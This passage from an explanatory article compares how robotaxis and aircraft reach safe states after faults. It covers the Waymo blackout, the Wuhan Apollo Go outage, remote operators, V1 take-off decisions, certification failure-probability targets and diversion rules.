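During the outage, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it said it would give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and would revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The extra information should reduce the number of requests to remote assistants. But the assistants presumably caught some mistakes, and Waymo did not publish how often one had told a car to wait when it was about to go.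 It also did not say how many cars got stuck, or for how long.

An earthquake or a large fire could cause a similar surge in requests just when ambulances need the roads. Koopman said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to the blackout by demanding some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. In late 2024, according to Smith, a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies, but the US Department of Transportation has since disbanded the committee.

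The Cruise crash and the blackout make it difficult to set one rule about waiting for a human. Waiting a few seconds after a collision does little harm, because collisions are rare and the assistants are usually free. Waiting as long at every dark traffic light does more harm when a whole district loses power and many cars need help at once. So how long a car waits should depend on the source of its uncertainty and on how many other cars are likely to face the same uncertainty.

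### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stopped in the road. More than 100 cars from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

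The passengers could open the doors, but some did not dare to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. One passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an employee who blamed a network fault, and got out. Other passengers apparently got no useful help from the button.

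Police reported no injuries. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stationary cars. Both accounts can be true, since not every collision injures someone.

The cause is less certain. The police cited only a "system failure". 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them on the spot. The employee's remark about a network fault fits this. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) from the financial news site FintecDaily.

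If the lost connection was the cause, the cars presumably still had working sensors, brakes and steering, so they should have been able to leave the traffic lane wherever there was room, or drive on to the next exit. In Smith's terms, stopping in the lane would then have fallen short of the expected MRC. A lost connection would also explain why so many cars stopped together. Faults in individual cars tend to occur at different times and places, but hundreds of cars may depend on one cloud service. If many cars stop in the lane at once, they can close a road, even where a single stopped car would be tolerable.

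Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. On 2 April the city's transport bureau announced an investigation, told the company to fix the problems and promised to publish the results. In August users found that they could book cars again in some outlying districts, away from the busiest roads. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, probably the text that became GB 44721:2026, addresses the suspected cause. It requires an automated driving system (ADS) to respond reasonably using its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

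### Why is it hard to leave an MRC?

Once a car has stopped, somebody has to decide what to do with it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this decision for privately used cars. They list nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and sort them into three groups:

- **Driving failures within the operational design domain (ODD).** These include accidents, hardware and software faults, a lost radio link, and sudden changes such as flash ice or a landslide.
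- **Reaching the limits of the ODD.** An example is a driver who fails to take over as the car leaves its ODD.
- **Events that the design did not take into account.** These include careless behaviour by passengers and combinations of events that nobody had imagined.

How a stopped car can resume driving depends on why it stopped. A car that stopped for heavy rain can continue once the rain has passed, but waiting will not fix a failed power supply.

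A remote operator must first find out what went wrong and check the car's condition. The operator can then return it to traffic, leave it where it is, or let it "limp" to a better place with its remaining performance. Most of the information for this decision comes from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. The operator may also be looking after several cars, and may have to deal with an emergency after hours without incident. Kröger and Brettin therefore expect mistakes to be fairly likely, though less so as operators gain experience.

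National rules give operators different powers. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move the car if the automated driving system cannot. Kröger and Brettin complain that the rules leave most of the procedure undefined, especially when the original fault remains, although the EU allows some slow movement to a nearby spot.

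A car stopped in a motorway lane is the most urgent case, and there is a strong reason to move it to the shoulder. But the operator's connection could drop halfway and leave the car in a worse position, or the fault that stopped it could make it swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have got used to a stationary obstacle may also be confused when it starts to move. In town, speed differences are smaller and stopped cars are more common, so the operator usually has more time.

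A car that has stopped on the hard shoulder has to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic to rejoin the motorway. Even if the car has recovered completely, the operator may reasonably decide to leave it there.

Sometimes the risk of staying and the risk of moving are both above the accepted threshold. Kröger and Brettin think this could also create legal problems for the operator, who has to choose one of them. They suggest restricting the ODD in advance, so that a car does not drive on roads where its manoeuvre could end in an unacceptable place. In Wuhan, this would mean keeping a robotaxi off an elevated ring road unless it could reliably get to an exit or a refuge after losing its connection. The restriction would be expensive, since fast roads are useful to a taxi service, but it would let engineers make the decision when they have time to think, instead of leaving it to an operator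 whose car is already in the middle lane.

The evidence behind this analysis is modest. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the triggers using "scenario trees", chains of yes-or-no questions that lead from a trigger to possible outcomes. They drew up the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The risk levels in the illustration of the operator's choices were not measured. In most of the cases studied, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC, but this finding comes from the diagrams, not from the record of real cars. The trees can help a manufacturer find situations it has overlooked, but their branches have no probabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate how often those situations will occur.

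### The case for stopping

Stopping is still a reasonable default for cars despite these cases. The Cruise car's emergency braking brought it to a halt within two seconds of hitting the woman, and its later stop ended the dragging. The car injured her further between those stops, when it moved off again. In San Francisco, Waymo relieved the congestion partly by having its cars stop somewhere else.

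A stationary car also adds no kinetic energy to a collision. The energy available to damage two cars grows with the square of the speed at which they meet, so hitting a stopped car at 30 km/h involves about a ninth of the energy of hitting it at 90 km/h. Stopping therefore removes most of the danger on a slow street, but only the stopped car's share on a fast road. If a car doing 90 km/h runs into one doing 70 km/h, they meet at 20 km/h. If the car in front has stopped, they meet at 90 km/h, with about 20 times the energy.

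Stopping also gives people time to respond. Someone can look through the cameras, passengers can get out if it is safe, and a repair crew can come. Cruise's support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the crash, far longer than any car could safely drive with somebody trapped beneath it. If the software has misunderstood the scene, each extra second of driving can add to the harm, while stopping at least leaves the scene as it is for somebody else to interpret.

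More than 100 such stops in Wuhan, with no reported injuries, give a rough indication of how often stopping is harmless. If these had been 100 independent trials, the result would still be statistically compatible with an injury rate of up to about 3% per stop, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no injuries. The stops were not independent, as they all happened on one evening in one city, so the true rate is even less certain. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed add little evidence, since those were successful crossings rather than stops.

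### Stops that need not be reported

A useful harm rate would require records of how often cars stop, where and for how long. Kröger and Brettin cite a similar proposal, under which the acceptability of an MRC can be judged only by considering how often the manoeuvre occurs, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

The UN's draft reporting rules had a second gap besides the one for an MRC reached in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE pointed out in an April 2026 note that manufacturers did not have to report a car that reached its MRC but was then involved in "conflicts" while it stood there. The summary does not define "conflicts", but the word presumably covers cases such as other drivers having to swerve around the car.

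Under the April wording, which the drafters have since revised, a manufacturer would not have had to list a robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road among the failures, provided the stop counted as an MRC. Other reporting duties might still cover a crash. But if the car stood there for two hours while drivers narrowly missed it, the manufacturer could have recorded the stop as a successful fallback.

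The Cruise crash shows how much a report can leave out if it ends too early. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging that followed. The company included the dragging only in its 30-day report on 2 November, after California had suspended Cruise's permits. The manoeuvre had worked if judged only by its end state, because the car had stopped in the outermost lane.

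## Why can an aircraft in flight not simply stop?

Air supports an aircraft in flight but gives way beneath it, so an aeroplane has to keep moving forward and a helicopter or multirotor drone has to keep pushing air downwards. Both use energy, whereas a parked car needs none to stay where it is. The aircraft therefore has to come down before its energy runs out.

### An aeroplane needs speed

The lift on a wing is

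*L = ½ρv²SC*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed through it, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air. Because the speed is squared, an aeroplane that slows to half its speed loses three quarters of its lift if nothing else changes. The pilot can compensate by raising the nose, which increases *C*. But beyond a critical angle the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, the lift drops and the aeroplane stalls. eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, defines the stalling speed as the lowest steady speed at which the aeroplane is controllable.

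No airliner can fly at anything close to a standstill. In level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, so the stalling speed is √(2*W*/*ρSC*), where *ρ* is the air density, *S* is the wing area and *C* is the maximum lift coefficient. For example, an airliner with a mass of 60 tonnes, a wing area of 120 m² and a maximum lift coefficient of 1.5 stalls at about 263 km/h near sea level. If its flaps raise the coefficient to 2.5, it can slow to about 204 km/h. At 11,000 metres, where the air is less than a third as dense, it stalls at roughly 480 km/h with the flaps retracted.

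A pilot can usually recover from a stall by lowering the nose and letting the aeroplane pick up speed as it descends. This takes height, which is scarce just after take-off and just before landing.

### A hovering craft needs power

A multirotor can stand still in the air, but only by throwing air downwards. In the ideal case, the air passes through the rotors at a speed *u* and ends up moving at 2*u*. If the rotors have a total area *A*, a mass of *ρAu* passes through them each second. The thrust is then *T* = 2*ρAu*², and the power is

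*P = Tu = √(T³/2ρA)*

A 2 kg drone weighs about 20 newtons. With 0.2 m² of rotor area in sea-level air, *u* is 6.4 metres per second and the ideal power is about 128 watts. Real motors and rotors waste some energy. At 60% efficiency, the battery has to supply about 213 watts, so a 100 watt-hour battery lasts roughly 28 minutes.

Doubling a drone's battery capacity does not double its hover time, because the drone must also lift the extra weight. If a second 100 watt-hour battery weighs half a kilogram, the drone needs about 298 watts and can hover for 40 minutes, only 43% longer than with one battery.

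### Gliding uses up height

An aeroplane that loses its engines can maintain its speed by descending. How far it gets depends on its glide ratio, the distance it covers for each metre of height it loses. From 3,000 metres, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a range of 30 kilometres in still air. At 40 metres per second, the glide lasts 12.5 minutes. A headwind of 10 metres per second shortens the distance over the ground to 22.5 kilometres, and the aeroplane loses more height when it turns.

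The choice of landing places can shrink within seconds. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. The pilot landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. In *Certifiable Autonomous Flight Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the aerospace engineer Atkins (2011) describes how an automated flight planner would have handled the case. The planner found glide paths back to LaGuardia in less than a second. One runway was within reach only if the aircraft began to turn back within about 10 seconds of losing thrust, and two others remained within reach for about 10 seconds more.

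Atkins believes that such a planner could have brought the aircraft back to the airport if air traffic control had cleared the departing traffic. This is plausible, but someone would also have had to determine within those 20 seconds that the engines would not recover. Waiting a few seconds does little harm in a car after a collision, but it would have greatly reduced Flight 1549's chance of reaching a runway.

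### Circling and hovering are pauses

Airliners often circle while they wait for a runway, and a drone can hover while its operator decides what to do. Waiting in the air is useful if a storm is about to pass or the crew need time to deal with a fault. But neither circling nor hovering can serve as an end state, because both consume energy and need working controls and sensors.

Suppose an airliner has 3,000 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute, and needs 1,600 kg to reach another airport and land there with a reserve. It can circle for 35 minutes. After that it is still flying normally, but it no longer has enough fuel to land at the other airport with that reserve, and having that option was what made it safe to wait.

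A parked car can stay where it is with its computer switched off, but a circling aeroplane needs working control surfaces and reliable information about its speed, height and attitude. It also needs more lift than in straight flight, because part of a banked wing's lift acts sideways. At a bank angle of 30 degrees, lift has to exceed weight by 15%, which raises the stalling speed by about 7%. A hovering multirotor must continually adjust its rotor speeds to stay level, and without some measure of its position it drifts with the wind.

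The fault that makes a pause desirable may also limit how the aircraft can fly. In Atkins's example, an F-16 fighter with an aileron (one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft) jammed at 10 degrees can fly steadily in a straight line only at low speed. Atkins proposes that the automation find out step by step which steady states the damaged aircraft can still hold, then plan a landing that uses only those.

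A hovering drone meets SAE's description of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" only temporarily at best, because its controller must keep making corrections to hold it stable and its battery will eventually run out.

### The risk of getting down

An aircraft can stay stopped only on the ground, and to get there it has to pass through one of the riskiest parts of the flight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. The table compares the share of these accidents in each phase with the time that phase takes in a 90-minute flight.

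| Phase | Share of flight time | Share of fatal accidents | Share of deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, loading or taxiing | Not counted | 6% | 0% |
| Take-off and initial climb | 2% | 22% | 18% |
| Climb | 14% | 10% | 31% |
| Cruise | 57% | 10% | 6% |
| Descent | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Initial approach | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Final approach and landing | 4% | 48% | 39% |

Final approach and landing take less than four minutes of such a flight but account for 15 of the 31 fatal accidents. Cruise takes 51 minutes and accounts for three. Fatal accidents are therefore about 70 times as frequent per minute in final approach and landing as in cruise.

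With so few accidents, the factor of 70 is only a rough estimate. Boeing also leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, because its official category was still "unknown or undetermined". Including it would only slightly reduce the share of fatal accidents during final approach and landing, to 15 of 32, but would change the distribution of deaths more. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation analysis of Boeing's data found almost the same share in the decade to 2013, 34 of 72 (47%), although there were more than twice as many fatal accidents in that period.

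In absolute terms, the risk is tiny. The airline association IATA (2026) counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. If about half of these accidents occur during final approach and landing, as in Boeing's data, there is roughly one fatal accident in those phases per 12 million flights. Most landing accidents are much less serious. Of the 16 that Boeing recorded in 2025, ten were tail strikes on the runway that injured no one.

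Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase* attributes the difficulty of approach and landing to the workload of the crew, who have to navigate, reconfigure the aircraft and talk to air traffic control, often in crowded airspace or bad weather. The aeroplane also has to fly slowly enough to stop on the runway but fast enough not to stall, and it has little height left in which to correct a mistake.

Every flight has to end in a landing, so circling postpones the landing risk and adds the risk of the extra time in the air. These figures are therefore not a reason for an aircraft in trouble to stay up longer. The crew can, however, make the landing easier, for example by choosing a longer runway or waiting for better weather.

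### Why crews stop before V1 and fly after it

At the start of its take-off run, an aeroplane can stop much as a car can. A few seconds before it leaves the ground, it may no longer have enough runway to stop. The speed that separates these two situations is called V1, and it varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway, the weather and other factors.

eCFR defines V1 in two ways. It is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking, if the aircraft is to come to rest within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after an engine failure and still reach the required height within the take-off distance.

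The US aviation regulator's pilot guide, FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, explains how the calculation works:

- **Stopping.** All engines accelerate the aircraft until something goes wrong at least one second before V1. The pilot starts to stop at V1, using full wheel braking and the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings. On a dry runway, the calculation does not count on reverse thrust.
- **Going.** An engine fails at least one second before V1. The aircraft accelerates on the remaining thrust, lifts off and reaches a height of 35 feet (about 11 metres) by the end of the required distance.

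A higher V1 makes it harder to stop, because the aircraft has more speed to lose and less runway left, but easier to continue the takeoff, because all the engines have been working for longer before one fails. On a runway of fixed length, a higher V1 therefore lowers the maximum weight at which the aircraft can stop and raises the maximum weight at which it can continue. The two limits meet at the "balanced field" point, which gives the greatest permissible weight but leaves no spare runway for a late decision.

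Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", but the FAA considers this misleading. A pilot who only begins to decide at V1 will brake after it. Suppose V1 is 150 knots (278 km/h), the aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second, and it can brake at 3.5 metres per second squared. If the pilot starts braking at V1, the aircraft needs 851 metres to stop. If the pilot starts two seconds later, the aircraft has covered another 158 metres and reached 158 knots. On a runway with only 851 metres left at V1, it would run off the end at about 150 km/h.

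Wrongly continuing a takeoff is less dangerous than wrongly rejecting one because the aircraft still gets into the air, though its margin may be thin after an engine failure. The FAA estimates that if an engine fails two seconds before V1 and the pilot continues, an aircraft at its weight limit will cross the end of the runway at 15 to 30 feet, compared with 35 feet if the engine fails one second before V1. With all engines working, it will cross at about 150 feet.

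Below V1, the crew can stop on the runway. Above it, they should take off even with a failed engine, unless the aircraft cannot fly safely, for example because several engines have failed or its nose will not lift. Once in the air, they should aim to reach a lasting end state at the next landing.

### What happens when crews stop too late?

The FAA guide is part of a training package that Boeing and other companies developed after a series of accidents. It estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000, usually without difficulty. More than three quarters of these rejections begin at 80 knots or less, and about 2% begin above 120 knots.

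By the end of 2003, Western-built jets had run off the runway after 97 rejected take-offs. The FAA classes 40 of these overruns as serious incidents and the other 57 as accidents, which killed more than 400 people. In 55% of the 97 cases, the crew began to stop above V1. *Takeoff Safety*, a set of slides from the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO, reports that 25% began at or below V1 and that the speed was unknown in 21%. Beginning to stop by V1 is therefore important but not always enough, since the runway may be slippery or the crew may brake badly.

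*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), written for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, compared cases from before and after the training package came out in 1993. The two studies overlap in time, but their cases were chosen differently.

| | FAA guide | van Es |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1959–2003 | 1980–2008 |
| Aircraft | Western-built jets | Jets and turboprops of at least 5,500 kg |
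| Cases | 97 overruns | 135 accidents and serious incidents |
| Stop begun above V1 | 55% | All, by selection |
| Crew should have continued | 52% | 51% up to 1993, 44% afterwards |

In 90% of van Es's cases, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. This figure probably overstates the danger of a late stop, because the study leaves out rejected takeoffs that ended without an accident or serious incident. Many aircraft take off below their weight limit and have runway to spare. At London Gatwick in June 2024, a first officer responded to the automated "V1" call by pulling back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column, and could not explain why. Masson reports in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* that the aircraft stopped with about 700 metres to spare, though its brakes caught fire. Even so, most of the overruns happened on runways longer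 than the aircraft's weight required, according to the FAA.

The rate of these accidents and serious incidents fell by about 25% after 1993, but van Es cannot say how much of this was due to the training. More reliable engines, better tyres and newer cockpits that suppress minor warnings during take-off may also have helped. The evidence that decisions improved is even weaker. The share of wrong decisions fell from 51% to 44%, but the share that van Es could not classify rose from 16% to 24%. Among the decisions he could classify, about 60% were wrong before the training and 58% after it.

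One reason is that V1 is calculated for an engine failure, but 82% of the late rejected takeoffs after 1993 in van Es's sample had causes unrelated to the engines, such as a burst tyre or a wrongly loaded aircraft. A burst tyre can shake an aircraft so violently that the pilot believes it cannot fly. Pilots also need time to react. In an airline's 1970 simulator study that van Es cites, 35% of pilots took more than two seconds to act after the first call that an engine had failed.

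Even so, the evidence favours continuing the take-off in most cases. The FAA found almost no passenger or cargo flights on which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft then could not. That finding long predates November 2025, when a UPS cargo aircraft in Louisville lost its left engine just after its nose lifted, then crashed, killing 14 people. Both studies also acknowledge that the verdicts on individual crews rely on hindsight. OPSGROUP's *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1* cites a 2017 accident with an MD-83 airliner as a case where stopping above V1 was right.

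### Do aircraft really have no safe state?

An aircraft "cannot simply pull over to the side of the road", as the roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts wrote in Aerospace Testing International in June 2026. An airliner cruising without a fault is in a safe state by Stolte and colleagues' risk-based definition, so the stronger claim people sometimes make, that an aircraft has no safe state, is false by that definition. However, an aircraft in flight has no safe state that lasts without fuel, control or attention.

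Even this narrower claim does not hold for an aircraft on the ground. A taxiing airliner can brake and wait, and for most faults it should. The main risks of stopping are the same as for a car. According to Boeing, an airliner taxiing in Phoenix in June 2025 stopped so abruptly that somebody was seriously injured. An aircraft that halts on an active runway blocks other traffic, as a car does in a live lane. A stationary aircraft can also catch fire, as an Airbus A321 did at the gate in Busan in January 2025. But only two of the decade's 31 fatal accidents happened while the aircraft was parked, loading or taxiing, and nobody on board died in either.

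An airship with enough helium can stay up with its engines off, because each cubic metre of the gas lifts about a kilogram at sea level whether or not the airship is moving. But without power it drifts with the wind. In a wind of 10 metres per second it travels 36 kilometres in an hour, perhaps towards a power line or an airport. Its lift also changes as the gas warms, cools or leaks. An airship can therefore wait much longer than an aeroplane, but somebody still has to land and moor it.

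A small drone has nobody on board, so over empty ground it may be able to reach a safe state by falling. Atkins argues that a small unmanned aircraft that crashes on undeveloped land poses a negligible risk to people and property. Its flight software could therefore steer away from populated areas and then deliberately end the flight, though the operator would lose the drone.

In May 2026, almost 90 drones from a light show fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour, reportedly because of radio interference. Nobody was hurt, but the same failure over a crowd could have killed people. A 2 kg drone that falls from 100 metres can hit the ground with nearly 2,000 joules of energy. Switching off the motors is therefore fail-safe only where the drone can fall without hitting anyone, and a drone that relies on this fallback has to keep to such routes.

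## What does aviation do instead of stopping?

An aircraft in flight has no safe state that lasts, so aviation relies on two protections. Engineers design aircraft so that the functions needed for flight keep working after a failure, and airlines plan flights so that there is always somewhere to land within reach. An aircraft needs both because even a faultless airliner must land before its fuel runs out, and the crew must be able to steer it to a runway.

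The requirement for *continued safe flight and landing* includes both protections. *CS 25.671 General*, part of the rules for large aeroplanes from the EU aviation regulator, EASA, defines this as the ability to keep flying under control and land at an aerodrome "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". An aircraft that can cruise normally but cannot slow down enough to land does not meet the definition.

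### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US guidance on failures in airliners, ranks the possible effects of a failure by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. EASA's equivalent guidance uses the same terms.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
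| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure normally counts as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this directly would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total,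 or one per billion hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour adds up over the life of a successful type of airliner. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit then has about a 9% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet during those years. If there really were 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be about nine. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit, and the FAA stresses that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

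### Why a low probability is not enough

With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be catastrophic. Engineers have to assume that any one part may fail on any flight, so they usually provide a second way of doing the same job. Suppose a function has two independent channels, each of which fails about three times in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 9 in 10 billion, just within the target.

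This calculation holds only if somebody notices when one channel fails. If a channel can fail silently and nobody checks it for 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 1.5% of the time. The probability of losing both channels then rises to about 4.5 in 10 million per hour, roughly 450 times the target. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where they can and otherwise to limit how long they last. One method it accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. This channel would then need a check at least every 33 hours.

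Two channels that share a power supply can also fail together. The FAA treats a set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

The FAA calls this approach "fail-safe design", although in Stolte and colleagues' scheme an aircraft that keeps flying on its second hydraulic system is fail-operational or fail-degraded.

Some failures are survivable only if the crew respond correctly. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of a crew error. Engineers may instead assume that the crew will succeed if the pilots can recognise the warning and the workload is reasonable. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed how dangerous this assumption can be. In each, one faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.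 Congress passed a law in response in 2020. Following that law, the FAA's 2024 guidance calls for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly.

### Two categories of air taxi

EASA applies the same thinking to air taxis and other small aircraft that take off vertically. An aircraft in Category Enhanced must be capable of continued safe flight and landing after a critical failure of its lift or thrust. Only these aircraft may fly over congested areas or carry paying passengers. An aircraft in Category Basic need only be capable of a controlled emergency landing, in which the pilot can still choose where to touch down and the occupants have reasonable protection from serious injury. The landing may damage the aircraft.

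The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA planned to apply the one-in-a-billion target to Category Enhanced. For Category Basic, EASA relaxes the target as the number of passengers falls, reaching 1 in 10 million per hour for an aircraft that carries at most one passenger.

The categories differ because of what the aircraft flies over. A pilot who has to land at once can probably find a field in farmland but may find nowhere safe in a city, so an aircraft flying over a city has to be able to keep flying until it reaches a place to land. Helicopter rules already worked in a similar way. EASA's *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII* describes a Category A helicopter as having several engines and enough performance to either fly on safely or abandon the take-off safely if one engine fails.

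### When should an automatic landing continue?

In thick fog, the autopilot may have to land the aircraft. *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII* (2022), the British version of the European definitions, defines a Category IIIB landing as one in which the crew can see between 75 and 200 metres along the runway. The decision height, at which they must see enough to land or else climb away, is below 100 feet (30 metres), or there is none. At an approach speed of 140 knots (72 metres per second), an aircraft covers 75 metres in about a second, so a pilot could not reliably take over by sight if the autopilot failed just before touchdown.

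Landings with no decision height therefore need a fail-operational autopilot, which has enough independent channels to complete the landing after one has failed. A simpler, fail-passive autopilot disconnects after a failure without disturbing the flight path, but the pilot must then complete the landing.

If a channel fails above the *alert height*, often 100 or 200 feet above the runway, the crew should go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away to try again or fly elsewhere. If it fails below that height, they should let the remaining channels land the aircraft. Like V1 during take-off, the alert height is a point that engineers fix in advance, where the right response to the same fault changes.

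This is because the risk of continuing to land falls as the aircraft descends, while the risk of going around rises. An aircraft on a normal approach at 140 knots descends about 3.8 metres a second, so it needs about 80 seconds to land from 1,000 feet and about 8 seconds from 100 feet. If the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails before touchdown is about 1 in 450,000 from 1,000 feet and 1 in 4.5 million from 100 feet. Going around becomes harder near the ground because the engines take several seconds to reach full thrust, and the aircraft keeps sinking before it starts to climb.

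If a manufacturer designs an aircraft for Category III weather, such as thick fog, the FAA normally expects it to calculate the risk as though the aircraft will certainly meet that weather. The manufacturer can't lower the calculated risk by factoring in how rare thick fog is.

### Alternates

Going around is only useful if the aircraft has enough fuel and somewhere to land. Before departure, crews therefore often choose an alternate, an airport where they can land if they cannot use their destination. The fuel plan covers the trip, the flight to the alternate and a final reserve, which for a jet is usually enough for 30 minutes of holding.

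When the weather is good enough for take-off but too poor for landing again at the same airport, the crew need a take-off alternate nearby. *Annex IV Commercial Air Transport Operations* (2015), a British version of the European operating rules, also requires airlines to prepare an obstacle-free route for use if something goes wrong after take-off. The route must let the aircraft continue safely en route, or land at the departure airport or the take-off alternate.

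The same rules cover an engine failure later in the flight. An airliner with one engine out usually cannot hold its normal cruising altitude, so the airline has to show that the aircraft could clear the terrain if the engine failed at any point on the route. The aircraft must also still be able to climb when it is 1,500 feet above the airport where it will land, presumably so that the crew has some room to manoeuvre if the approach goes wrong.

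### How far from a runway may a twin-engine aircraft fly?

Under US rules, a twin-engine airliner must normally stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. To fly farther away, an airline needs approval for extended operations, or ETOPS. Regulators began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and they now allow some aircraft to go beyond that.

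Longer diversions require more reliable engines. The table gives the US limits in engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. A manufacturer has to keep the world fleet's average at or below one limit, and an airline has to investigate if its own 12-month average exceeds another.

| Approved diversion time | World fleet | One airline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 at first, later 0.02 | 0.05 |
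| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose one engine shuts down three hours from the nearest suitable airport. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the other engine has a 1 in 50,000 chance of shutting down in any given hour, and about a 1 in 17,000 chance of shutting down during the diversion.

That risk applies only after one engine has failed. On a ten-hour flight the two engines run for a total of 20 hours, so the chance that either shuts down is 1 in 2,500. If every shutdown led to a three-hour diversion, the aircraft would lose both engines about once in 42 million flights, or 2.4 times in a billion flight hours. This is close to the target of "on the order of" one in a billion, for which the FAA may accept up to three. The true figure should be lower because many shutdowns happen much nearer to an airport.

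But the calculation only works if the engines fail independently. The geese that hit US Airways Flight 1549 stopped both engines at once. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines aircraft, and it lost them one after another on a flight from Miami. The crew restarted one and landed safely. ETOPS rules now limit the work that the same mechanic may do on both engines, because the same mistake could disable both.

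A long diversion also depends on systems other than the engines. Fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. The FAA warns that a fluid leak may become critical on an unusually long flight, even if it would not matter on an average one. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board lost all its fuel over the Atlantic, partly because the crew had fed fuel to the side that was leaking. Both engines stopped, but the crew had already turned towards an airport in the Azores. Everyone survived because the aircraft was close enough to glide there, which took about 19 minutes.

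### "Immediately", "as soon as possible" and "as soon as practicable"

Not every fault requires the nearest landing place. Flight manuals, especially for helicopters, often use three graded instructions. The wording and the faults vary between manufacturers, but a typical scheme looks like this:

| Instruction | What the pilot should do | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Land immediately | Come down at once, even on water or among trees if there is nothing better | A fire that will not go out, a gearbox about to fail |
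| Land as soon as possible | Go to the nearest place where a safe landing is possible, such as a field | Metal particles in the gearbox oil |
| Land as soon as practicable | Choose a suitable airport, but do not prolong the flight | A failed generator, the loss of one of two hydraulic systems |

Each instruction balances the quality of the landing place against the time in the air. A helicopter with a failed generator can fly for another half hour to reach an airport with engineers and a fire service. If a helicopter's gearbox is breaking up, flying for that long is much more dangerous than landing in a rough field. EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* makes a related distinction for large aeroplanes. An emergency procedure calls for immediate action to protect the aircraft and its occupants from serious harm, while an abnormal procedure keeps the aircraft airworthy enough for continued safe flight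 and landing.

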